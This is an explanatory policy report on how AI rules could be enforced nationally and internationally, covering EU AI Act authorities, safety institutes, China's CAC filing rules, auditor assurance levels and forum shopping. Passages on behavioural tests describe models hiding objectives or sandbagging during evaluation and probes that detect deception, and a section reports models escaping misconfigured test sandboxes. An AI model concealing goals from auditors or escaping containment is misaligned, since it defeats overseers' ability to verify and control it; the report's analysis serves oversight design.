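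To make up for this, the Act created a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) explains that both national authorities and the AI Office can ask the panel for help. Its members can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a risk at EU level. All 60 places are now filled, and an Oxford computer scientist is the lead adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

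It is harder for outsiders to give a national authority independence from its government. The Act requires national authorities to be impartial, but in June the contact point in both Ireland and Hungary was the minister responsible for enterprise. Such a minister may want to attract the companies that the authority has to punish. Ireland planned to pass the role to a new National AI Office.

Each member state also needs a *notifying authority*, which decides which private firms may assess high-risk AI products before sale. The authority checks each applicant's competence and independence, then informs the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects in time, the firm becomes a *notified body*, the Act's version of an accredited auditor.

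Notified bodies assess only some biometric systems and AI in products, such as medical devices, that already need an outside assessment under other EU laws. Developers of most other high-risk systems, including those used for hiring and credit, assess themselves. When the Commission first proposed the Act, Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, called for stronger safeguards on self-assessment and for vague requirements to be turned into verifiable criteria. Developers choose and pay the notified bodies that assess them, as factories in Gujarat did when their auditors misreported pollution. Notified bodies do not assess general-purpose models in this role, so an AI agreement could copy the EU's process for appointing them but could not simply adopt their existing duties.

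Notified bodies nevertheless fit the definition of a deputy better than national regulators do. The notifying authority can withdraw a firm's status, and the Commission can do so if the authority fails to act. The Commission has no such power over a national regulator. Its main remedy when a member state breaks the rules is an infringement procedure, which can take years and end in the EU's Court of Justice.

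### Late authorities and later deadlines

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. Pinto found that 13 had not announced a choice one week before the deadline. Sixteen still had not fully complied in November 2026, according to Oikonomikos Tachydromos' *Ευρώπη: Αδυναμία συνεννόησης για την ΑΙ* (2026). Six (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia) had no authority, and the other ten had made a provisional choice that still needed formal approval. The Commission confirmed these figures. The Future of Life Institute had counted Hungary as complete in June on the basis of a 2025 government decree, so the two counts may use different definitions, or Hungary's position may have changed.

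The delay has done less damage than it could have, because the EU has also postponed many of the rules that these authorities will enforce. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, moved the start date for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. But some rules already apply, including bans on certain uses and a duty to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. From 2 December 2026, the Act will also ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. A state without an authority has nobody to enforce these rules under the Act, although its police and data protection authority may be able to use other laws.

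Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, has asked the Commission to start infringement procedures. Six EU members still had no authority 15 months after the deadline, even though the EU has a court and can fine its members. A global agreement would probably have more trouble of this kind. This supports the rule in the International AI Organization proposal that a state can be certified only once its regulator is working.

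The Commission's Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would give more of the work to its own AI Office, which would supervise products built on a general-purpose model if the same company makes both. The AI Office would then supervise ChatGPT as well as the model behind it. This would be more efficient but would add to the work of a small staff. The Omnibus also created an EU-level "sandbox" in which smaller companies can try out AI products under the AI Office's supervision. It remains unclear how the AI Office and national data protection authorities will share that supervision (Verfassungsblog, 2026).

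### Safety institutes: skill without powers

Most of the bodies that know the most about testing frontier models are AI safety institutes, not regulators. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) lists three strengths of these institutes: they combine technical expertise with government authority, already work together internationally, and can bring together domestic experts. The first institutes opened in the United Kingdom and the United States after the AI safety summit held in Britain in November 2023.

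The UK's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is the strongest of the national institutes. It has more than 100 technical staff, and by the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 advanced models for abilities such as hacking and helping to make biological weapons. It can also draw on the knowledge of the intelligence services, which few private auditors could match. But it is part of a government department, and no law obliges a developer to give it a model or to act on what it finds. If it found a serious danger a week before a release, it could warn the developer and ministers but could not delay the release.

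Its American counterpart has the same limits. It is part of the standards agency in the Department of Commerce and works through voluntary agreements with developers. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a mission more focused on national security and American competitiveness. The change shows that a new government can redirect such an institute without passing a law, which leaves it little independence.

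A bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced in September 2026 would give the same department a permanent AI Safety Board. Mills reports that the bill allows civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. The maximum penalty for a single violation lasting 30 days would be $7.5 million, which a large developer might accept paying for an early release. The maximum for a year would be about $91 million, still far less than 3% of a leading developer's turnover.

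Japan, Singapore and South Korea also have institutes. South Korea has gone furthest towards combining one with a regulator. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lets the science ministry investigate companies and impose fines, while a separate institute provides technical expertise. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose any for at least the first year. Japan's 2025 AI law contains no penalties. Singapore relies mostly on voluntary testing and cooperation. IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, reported that Jamin Tan, an official there, told a privacy conference in 2025 that a small country could not take a "take it or leave it approach" to global companies.

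An international network has linked many of these bodies since November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name fairly describes its work, which is mostly comparing test methods and running joint tests. The network could help a central body write test procedures, but it has no inspectors and cannot make a member act on a result. China is not a member. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has called for closer cooperation among national AI safety bodies, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

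### China's filing system

China's main AI regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has the legal powers that the British and American institutes lack. It is also an office of the Communist Party. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must assess the security of any chatbot that could influence public opinion and file the results with a provincial CAC office before offering the chatbot to the public. Officials there can test the chatbot themselves before they pass the application to the national office. The CAC has approved hundreds of services this way, and it can order a company to correct or suspend one.

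A technical standard from 2024 sets out much of the assessment. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers 31 types of risk, and its model must decline at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse. Most of the 31 risks concern content, such as challenges to state power, discrimination and false information. The assessment therefore does little to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or could escape human control. The filing rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China, so the CAC might never review a dangerous model in a laboratory.

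The CAC could add tests for dangerous capabilities to its existing procedure more quickly than the United States could create a licensing system. Chinese universities and institutes have some of the necessary expertise. They test models for such risks, and several have formed an association that acts as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. The bigger obstacle is the CAC's lack of independence. It can discipline a private company, but as an office of the ruling party it could hardly report a secret state project to a central body. An American agency under a cabinet secretary would have a similar problem, though journalists, courts and Congress might expose what it concealed.

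### The Clearview fine

A regulator with skill and legal power can still fail to enforce its decisions against a company abroad. Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition database from photographs on the internet and sold access to police forces. In 2022 Italy's data protection authority fined it €20 million and ordered it to delete the data it had collected in Italy. Guido Scorza, one of the authority's commissioners, told IAPP that by 2025 Clearview had neither paid the fine nor deleted the data. He said the company never responded when the authority notified it of the decision, and that no international convention made an Italian decision effective against an American company.

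Italy had a little more success with the Chinese company DeepSeek, because it could block the company's chatbot. But DeepSeek claimed that European privacy law did not apply to it, and Scorza said his authority could not do much more. A block protects Italian users from handing over more data, but it does not change how the company behaves elsewhere.

Clearview is an extreme case, because it had little to lose in Italy. A frontier developer with billions of euros in European sales has offices, bank accounts and customers within reach of European courts. Even then, fines can be slow to collect. IAPP cites an Irish Independent finding that Ireland's data protection regulator had collected only a small fraction of the fines it imposed over five years, and notes that companies can delay enforcement by challenging decisions. National enforcement is weakest against a developer that gives its model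 away, since the developer may have no sales in the country and users can keep their copies.

An agreement could close part of this gap by requiring national authorities to enforce one another's decisions. If Southland's regulator fined a Northland developer, Northland's authority would deliver the notice, secure the evidence and collect the money. Northland would want some right to object, for example if the developer had no chance to defend itself. The central body could decide such disputes, and could count repeated refusals against Northland when reviewing its recognition. These arrangements would not help against a company in a state that had not joined the agreement.

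### States without capacity

Most countries have no institute that can test frontier models, and many do not need one. A state with no developers and no large data centres mainly needs officials who can trace imported chips and respond to requests from abroad. A state with large data centres also needs inspectors who can count chips and read computing logs. Only the few states with frontier developers need their own model testers.

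However, even the necessary skills are scarce. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to August 2026. Most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in testing, verification and accountability. At most seven countries (fewer than 30%) had stable arrangements for sharing reports of incidents and near misses. These results may be too favourable, because public documents show little about how well a regulator works.

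One solution is for small states to share a regulator. Suppose 15 states each need five officials who know their own laws and 20 technical staff. Separately, they need 375 people. If they each keep five officials but share a technical team of 30, they need 105. The technical team could be regional, like the aviation bodies that ICAO allows, but each state would still have to give it a right of entry or send an official along. Sharing the power to punish is harder because it usually means giving up some sovereignty. Shared regulators have supporters even in the EU, where experts have called for a common digital agency to close gaps in enforcement (Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026)).

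A state could also borrow inspectors, as Thailand did from the British aviation regulator. This is faster than building an institution, and a few weeks' help may be enough if the state has only one large data centre. But a country might refuse American or Chinese inspectors for fear of espionage, so the best lenders would probably be countries such as Singapore, or the central body itself. Borrowed experts should also train local staff, or the state will have no one to check their work after they leave.

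### Should the institutes get enforcement powers?

The simplest way to create a strong national enforcer would be to give an existing AI institute the power to demand access to models and stop releases. Supporters can point out that voluntary access is least reliable when it matters most, because a developer that has found something alarming in its own model just before an expensive release has the strongest reason to keep outside testers away.

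The main worry about giving institutes enforcement powers is that developers would share less with them. Developers now let the British institute test some models before release, and engineers on both sides can discuss weaknesses openly. If the institute could fine them or delay a product, they might send lawyers to those meetings and answer only what the law required. Aviation offers some evidence for this. In 1975 the FAA set up a programme for pilots to report their own mistakes, but many did not trust the agency that could take away their licences. The next year NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports and removed the names. The programme still exists and has received more than a million reports.

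The choice between voluntary and compulsory sharing depends partly on which developers refuse to cooperate. Suppose there are eight developers. Under a voluntary system, six share all relevant information and two share none, whereas under compulsion all eight share 60% of it. If dangerous models are equally likely at each company, the voluntary system reveals 75% of the danger and compulsion reveals 60%. But if the two that refuse are each three times as likely as the others to have a dangerous model, they account for half the danger, so the voluntary system reveals only 50% while compulsion still reveals 60%.

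A compromise is to keep the tester and the enforcer separate. The law would guarantee the institute a minimum level of access, and a regulator would impose fines and order emergency stops. The institute would have to report certain findings to the regulator, such as a model that exceeded an agreed danger threshold or a developer that submitted a false version, but could keep the rest confidential. NASA's programme has similar exceptions for accidents and crimes. South Korea already divides the roles in roughly this way, though its fines are too small to show how developers would react to serious penalties.

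The EU's AI Office both tests models and can fine their developers, while the British institute tests models but cannot issue fines. Several of the same companies now deal with both, which will provide some evidence on whether developers share less with testers who can penalize them. If these companies start giving the British institute earlier or deeper access than they give the AI Office, that would support keeping testing and enforcement separate. The comparison will be imperfect, because a developer that must already show its model to the AI Office may have less reason to withhold it from the British institute.

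## Private AI auditors as enforcers

A national authority with too few staff to test every model could hire private auditors, as most flag states do for ships. But auditors can report only what they see, and at present AI auditors mostly see what developers choose to show them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) finds that outside evaluations usually happen when a developer invites or pays for them. Some developers have withheld details of their models or demanded results at very short notice.

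According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), auditors' contracts are mostly confidential and differ from case to case, so readers of an audit report may not know what the auditor was unable to examine. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with privileges similar to employees'. Kalkar and colleagues note tensions already arising over what these evaluators may publish.

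### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At higher levels, the auditor has more access and relies less on the developer's word.

| Level | Access | Duration | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Use of several versions of a model, plus a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Abilities that need skilled prompting, and any deliberate concealment |
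| AAL-2 (moderate) | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of training logs, computing records and staff interviews | Months | Negligence, selective reporting, and gaps between policy and practice | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 (high) | All models in full, and the right to examine any decision | Several years | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, and collusion between several parties |
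| AAL-4 (very high) | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

In January 2026, the paper judged that only AAL-1 was achievable. It forecast that AAL-2 would become practical by mid-2026, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly in late 2027, if large investments began soon. It recommends AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Several of its authors work at organisations that test AI models and could gain work from such audits, but they openly acknowledge that today's audits can show little.

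An AAL-2 auditor assumes that the developer is not actively deceiving it. Northland's regulator might accept that assumption about a local company that it can search and fine, but a rival state would not. Brundage and colleagues call AAL-4 "treaty-grade" and suggest that verifying cooperation between the United States and China might require it. Nobody can yet provide AAL-4, the level that an agreement between rivals needs most, so an agreement signed in 2027 would have to start with weaker audits and use chip counts, intelligence and informants to look for what the auditors miss.

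Money is not the main obstacle to auditing. The paper estimates, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels cost several million dollars a year. Even at $10 million per developer, auditing eight developers would cost $80 million a year, which is less than Britain earmarked for its AI institute.

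It is harder for auditors to know that nothing is missing. An employee can carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick, and an engineer can switch off a safeguard in seconds. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways to monitor and control AI models in use. Commercial technology already exists for 15 of them, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

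### Auditing a company or a model

An audit can be right about one model and still give a misleading picture of the company. The public chatbot may be well controlled while an internal research model has far wider permissions. A new tool or a weaker filter can make the chatbot more dangerous than the version the auditor tested. Two components that are safe alone can be unsafe together, and strong security around the chatbot does not protect the stored model from theft. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

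Kalkar and colleagues would attach each finding to a particular AI service, specifying its version, permitted uses and exclusions, and would not extend it to the developer or to other models. Both approaches are useful in an AI agreement. If Northland must test models before release, a certificate for each version is enough. If Northland must prevent training runs above a threshold, the auditor needs computing records for the whole company, because it would learn very little from testing one model.

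Kalkar and colleagues also object that plans for AI auditing focus on catastrophic risks and neglect everyday harms, such as harms from software that screens job applicants. This is a reasonable criticism of domestic policy. An international agreement has more reason to be narrow, because each state can regulate hiring software in its own territory without much help from other states.

### What behavioural tests cannot show

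Most audits rely on behavioural tests, in which the auditor gives a model tasks and records what it does. If the model writes a working cyber attack, the test proves that it can. Proving that a model lacks a hidden objective is much harder. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) points out that a model that hides an objective during testing can leave the same record as one without a hidden objective.

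As with sandbagging, more tests do not necessarily help. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that such a model would always recognise a test and behave well. After a thousand clean results, the chance is still 10%. If the whole set of tests had a 50% chance of exposing the objective, a clean result would reduce the auditor's estimate to

(0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 5%.

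Auditors can learn more by examining the model's internal activity. A *linear probe* is a simple statistical tool that looks for a pattern in that activity, such as one associated with deception. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged only 1% of honest ones. Even at these rates, if one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, a probe that checks 10,000 answers will flag about ten deceptive ones and 100 honest ones, so a flag would be a reason to investigate rather than proof of deception.

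Probes also need access to a model's internal workings, which independent auditors rarely have. Seth and Sankarapu compared the claims in 21 laws and other governance instruments with the access that outside testers normally get. Each of the seven they examined most closely, including the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention, contained at least one claim that this access was not enough to verify. They acknowledge that the comparison involved some judgement, that methods for looking inside models are not yet mature enough to verify the remaining claims, and that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower questions, such as whether a model is biased or has a particular ability.

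A certificate that a model has no hidden objectives would repeat the mistake of carbon credits that depended on something auditors could not observe. An auditor can honestly certify that a three-week search found no sign of deception. If an AI agreement demands more than that, it will favour auditors willing to certify things they do not know.

### Minimum conditions and management certificates

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, has published minimum conditions called AEF-1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. AEF-1 covers disclosure of who carried out an evaluation, what they examined, what limits they faced on access and publication, and whether they depended financially on the developer. Payment should not depend on the results, and evaluators should choose their own methods instead of confirming the developer's.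 These conditions make a report easier to judge, but a shallow evaluation could apparently meet them if it were reported honestly.

Companies can also obtain a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. A certified company has policies for AI, people responsible for them, and procedures for assessing risks and correcting problems. A related standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the firms that issue these certificates. Kalkar and colleagues suggest drawing on it when deciding which auditors to approve.

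A management certificate does not show that any particular model is safe. A developer could set a very permissive risk limit, follow its own procedures and keep its certificate. The certifier also has no duty to look for undeclared training runs. These certificates could still help an AI agreement, because an auditor can work much faster when a developer keeps good records. A central body could require a certificate from anyone applying for a licence, but should not accept it in place of an audit.

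### The American schemes of 2026

In September 2026 California passed SB 813, which creates a legal status for *independent verification organisations* (IVOs), private bodies that assess the risks of AI systems. *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to write the criteria for this status and procedures for suspending or ending it. Grounds for removal include conflicts of interest, false statements and poor cybersecurity. Companies do not have to hire an IVO, but those that do may pay it reasonable market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

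Illinois's SB 315 requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), whereas earlier laws rely mainly on what developers disclose about themselves (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). The audits begin in January 2028, a year after the rest of SB 315 takes effect (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The law also has rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developer, but Kalkar and colleagues found no public body responsible for approving them.

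On 29 September, President Trump and executives from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promise to have internal controls, an internal team to test them, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The National Law Review notes that the accord is voluntary and has no penalties. The accord does not say who qualifies as an auditor or require companies to publish the findings, but it suggests that turning the promises into law later may make sense.

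| Scheme | Compulsory audit? | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Who can remove the auditor's official status? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | No | The company | The company may pay | State agency |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The developer | The developer | No approving body |
| White House Accord | No | The company | Presumably the company | Nobody, as there is no official status |

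All three let the company choose its auditor, as Gujarat did when its auditors misreported pollution. California's IVOs are the closest to deputies, because a public body can revoke their status. If Illinois accepted only auditors that California had approved, the two laws together would come much closer to a working system.

The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by an independent verification organization licensed through the Department of Commerce. An international agreement could build on such a system, but other states would also need a way to question an American auditor's work.

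### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues want a new body, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), to supervise AI auditors. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It is a private non-profit organisation that sets standards for the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can bar them from doing it. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and budget.

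The AI version would accredit auditors, review their audits, publish its findings, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation. As a non-profit, it could pay more than a government agency and so compete for scarce experts. It could inspect an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. Developers would have to admit the second team, so the law should require them to.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest selecting audits for review at random, when an error would have serious consequences, or after a credible complaint. An auditor whose conclusion lacked support would have to repeat the analysis at its own expense. After serious or repeated failures, it would be barred from taking new work while the supervisor reviewed its status.

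The central body of an AI agreement could oversee the auditors itself or recognise a separate organisation that did. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) gets its power from a law that requires listed companies to use auditors registered with it. An international version would need similar laws in each member state. Brundage and colleagues suggest that several governments could appoint and remove its board members, so that no single government controls it. But the United States or China could then remove a member who had approved an unwelcome finding. Fixed terms, with removal only for misconduct, would be safer.

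### Who assigns the auditor and settles disputes

Kalkar and colleagues would take the choice of auditor away from developers. One body would decide which auditors qualify. A separately governed fund would collect compulsory fees from developers, then choose and pay the auditor for each case. American drug regulation is a partial precedent, because since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that help fund the government's review of their products.

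The auditor would write a plan before testing, setting out the question, the model version, the methods and the evidence it needed. The oversight body would check that the requests were proportionate. If the developer objected, it could offer alternative evidence, and an independent arbitrator would make a binding decision. An international version would need arbitrators acceptable to both the developer's home state and rival states.

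If important evidence was still missing, the auditor could report that it had too little to reach a conclusion. Without this option, a developer could hide its worst results and receive a report listing no problems. Under an AI agreement, an inconclusive report should have consequences, such as delaying the model's release until the developer supplied the evidence.

Part of the fund would be reserved for repeat tests and investigations after incidents, which neither the developers nor the original auditor could veto. One weakness is that the body that approves auditors would still oversee the fund. Leaders who had approved an incompetent auditor might be reluctant to pay for a test that exposed their mistake. An international agreement could avoid this by putting the fund and the approval of auditors under separate boards.

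Auditors could still have personal ties to developers even if they were paid centrally. Auditors and developers' staff often know one another and think alike about AI risks, so both could miss the same problems. Many experts also own shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the developer and require other team members to disclose theirs. They also report that other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's income. AI auditors with only a few clients would far exceed that share, so they would need a looser limit, other work, or payment from a fund.

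### Competing private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets*, legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose giving private bodies a larger role. Governments would set safety targets and license private regulators to meet them. Each developer would have to buy regulation from a licensed firm but could choose which one. The firms would write their own detailed rules and compete to find cheaper and better ways to meet the targets. Governments would check the results and withdraw the licences of firms that failed.

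Supporters of private regulators argue that governments struggle to hire AI specialists and are slow to update rules, while a private regulator could pay competitive salaries and replace an outdated test within weeks.

One objection is that developers would choose the most lenient firm. Kalkar and colleagues describe how this happened in finance before the 2008 crisis. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities. If one agency refused the top rating, a bank could go to another, and investors trusted ratings that understated the risk. Hadfield and Clark answer that governments would set the target and punish firms that missed it, so a lenient firm would lose its licence.

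That answer depends on governments being able to tell whether a firm has met the target. They could for car accidents, which are frequent enough to count. But suppose the target is at most a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe per developer each year, and a lenient regulator allows one in 100. If it supervised eight developers for five years, the chance of no catastrophe would be 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, so the regulator would probably have a perfect record while allowing ten times the permitted risk.

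Governments would therefore have to judge private regulators by more frequent events, such as security breaches, near misses and errors that back-checks reveal. A regulator could do well on these measures and still miss the rare dangers. Competition seems better suited to tasks whose quality the central body can measure directly, such as checking computing records.

An early version of California's SB 813 came fairly close to this arrangement. The attorney general would have designated private bodies for renewable three-year terms, and each would have certified AI models under its own plan for reducing risk. Certification would have given the developer a defence in lawsuits over harm caused by the model. A benefit like this encourages developers to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. The final law drops the scheme. According to CalMatters, an audit is now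 relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not settle the case.

### Which audits should stay in public hands

In a 2024 paper, Merlin Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing systems in other industries to work out which AI audits governments should carry out themselves. They recommend public involvement where the risks are high, the information is sensitive and outsiders find it hard to check a company's claims. They conclude that public bodies should take part in safety tests that require access to a model's internal workings. Private firms, under public supervision, could review management and security and run tests that only require using the model.

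This division fits the assurance levels fairly well. Private auditors can already do AAL-1 work, while Brundage and colleagues expect AAL-4 to need governments for legitimacy, enforcement and access to secret information. But governments don't yet have enough staff. Stein and colleagues think a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for this work, far more than the 36 in the EU's enforcement unit. Until governments hire them, national authorities could lead the most sensitive tests and bring in private specialists for particular tasks. An international agreement would also have to decide which government leads, since a state's public auditors may protect its own developers.

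### Supervising the auditors' test sites

Auditors' tests can also be dangerous. In 2026, misconfigured outside evaluations let AI models reach the systems of real companies. A realistic test of hacking ability may require switching off a model's safeguards and giving it working tools for attacking computers. If someone leaves a connection to the internet open, the model can attack real systems during the test.

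Accreditation should therefore cover where an auditor runs its tests as well as the skill of its staff. Kalkar and colleagues would have the oversight body check each auditor's physical security and cybersecurity, although mainly to protect developers' secrets. An AI agreement should add checks on containment. Before a dangerous test, a separate team could try to reach the internet from inside the test system. During the test, someone with the power to stop it should watch the model's activity. The auditor should have to report any escape to the national authority and the central body immediately.

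Running every test at the developer's site would avoid moving dangerous models, but the developer might observe the tests and train its next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments that prevent this. One option is a shared facility that a national authority runs and several auditors use. The central body would have fewer sites to inspect, and small auditors would not have to build their own. But the facility would hold the most capable models of several rival companies, so it would need protection against spies as well as against the models.

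## Keeping many enforcers consistent

Two auditors can reach different verdicts on the same model even when they share a test facility, and two regulators can respond differently to the same verdict. Suppose Northland's regulator stops the release of a model that Southland's regulator allows. The two countries may have different rules, their laboratories may have measured the model differently, or the regulators may agree on the facts but differ in how willing they are to punish. The central body has to find out which of these is the cause, because a better test protocol will not help if Southland's laboratory got the right result and the regulator ignored it.

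### Which differences do harm

Differences between national rules do little harm when their effects stay within each country. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which a group of government AI institutes tested two models in ten languages. The Canadian team noticed that a copyright prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested misuse under Canadian law, because the poem's copyright had expired there in 2016. It has not expired in countries that protect a work for 70 years after its author's death. Graders could therefore be right to accept a model's answer in Canada and to fail the same answer in those countries.

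Rules on dangers that cross borders, such as cyber attacks and biological weapons, need to match much more closely. Even here, states can disagree without noticing. At a UN meeting in July 2026, recorded in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, Syed Ahmed of the Indian technology company Infosys described his company's attempt to match up AI rules automatically. The EU's AI Act and an international standard both require "transparency", but he said the standard requires a model that people can explain, whereas the Act requires evidence such as system logs. A developer could therefore meet one requirement without meeting the other.

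Differences in measurement are useful only if they are deliberate. Two laboratories that attack a model in different ways may find more weaknesses than two that repeat the same test. But if their results differ because one used a smaller computing budget and did not report it, nobody learns anything about the model from the difference.

Some discretion over punishment is sensible, for example when a small company reports its own mistake. But discretion does harm when regulators use it to go easy on their country's largest developer. Such leniency is hard to spot from statutes, as the FATF found when countries scored far better on their money-laundering laws than on results. The central body could send every regulator the same anonymised case file and ask what penalty it would impose. If one would impose a large fine and another would send a warning letter, the evidence cannot explain the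 difference. Regulators might claim to be stricter than they are, so the central body should compare their answers with their real decisions.

### Forum shopping

*Forum shopping* means choosing the regulator or auditor expected to be most lenient. A developer can gain from trying several auditors even if all of them are honest and equally strict. Suppose each auditor wrongly passes an unsafe model 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. A developer that can try five auditors and show only the best result gets at least one pass with probability

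1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

Five basic audits would cost a developer $3 million at $600,000 each, the upper estimate given by Brundage and colleagues. That is cheap if a failed audit would hold up a major release. A developer that knows which auditor is weakest can expect to spend even less. If four auditors wrongly pass 5% of unsafe models and the fifth passes 30%, the average is still 10%, but a developer that goes straight to the fifth has a 30% chance of getting an unsafe model passed on the first attempt.

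Forum shopping also makes certificates less informative. Suppose 20% of models are unsafe, and auditors wrongly fail 10% of safe models and wrongly pass 10% of unsafe ones. If every model gets one audit, 2.7% of certified models are unsafe. If developers can try up to five times, and errors are independent across audits, the figure rises to 9.3%, even though each auditor is as accurate as before.

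A register of all attempts removes this advantage. The developer enters each audit before it begins, with a fingerprint of the model, and the auditor must enter the result, even if the developer cancels the audit. Similarly, medical journals have since 2005 refused to publish clinical trials that researchers had not registered in advance. With the error rates above, a single pass is nine times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one, but a record of one pass and four failures is 729 times as likely for an unsafe model as for a safe one. The developer would have done better to stop after the first failure and fix the model.

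A register makes repeated audits useful. If the central body requires three audits and goes by the majority, an unsafe model passes only 2.8% of the time. But a developer could evade the register by making a trivial change and presenting the result as a new model, or by paying for a confidential "readiness review" that is effectively an audit. Developers should therefore have to list earlier versions of the model and any trial audits.

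All of this assumes that auditors make independent mistakes, which is unlikely if they use the same tests. The table shows how often an unsafe model would pass if auditors shared some or all of their blind spots.

| Auditors' errors | One audit | At least one pass in five | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 41% | 2.8% |
| Partly shared (all auditors miss the same 5% of unsafe models) | 10% | 28% | 5.8% |
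| Fully shared | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Requiring every auditor to use identical methods makes them more likely to share the same errors. If they share all their errors, developers can't benefit from choosing between auditors, but regulators also learn nothing from a second audit. With a register, the central body can keep some variety in methods without letting developers exploit it.

### What the AI institutes found by testing together

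The international network of AI institutes, most of which have no power to compel developers, has published three joint testing exercises. In the first, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three public benchmarks, including one in 14 languages, to practise working together. Each team recorded settings such as how much randomness it allowed in the model's answers. NIST, the American standards agency, acknowledges that some of the benchmarks were probably too easy to be informative.

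The best evidence on how much the set-up matters comes from the third exercise, held in 2025 and described in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). In its cybersecurity part, the British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office tested two open models, E and F, on 79 hacking puzzles from the Intercode benchmark and 40 harder ones from Cybench. They agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per puzzle, the same software tools, a limit of 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) and a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how random a model's output is. They then varied the settings.

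| Change in set-up | Effect |
|---|---|
| Raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's average Intercode score fell by about 39%, while Model F was much less sensitive |
| Doubling the token limit | Almost no additional successes |
| Adding instructions on how to reason | Scores fell slightly, but the effect was not statistically significant |
| Removing one software tool | Scores fell somewhat, although both models usually found a way round |

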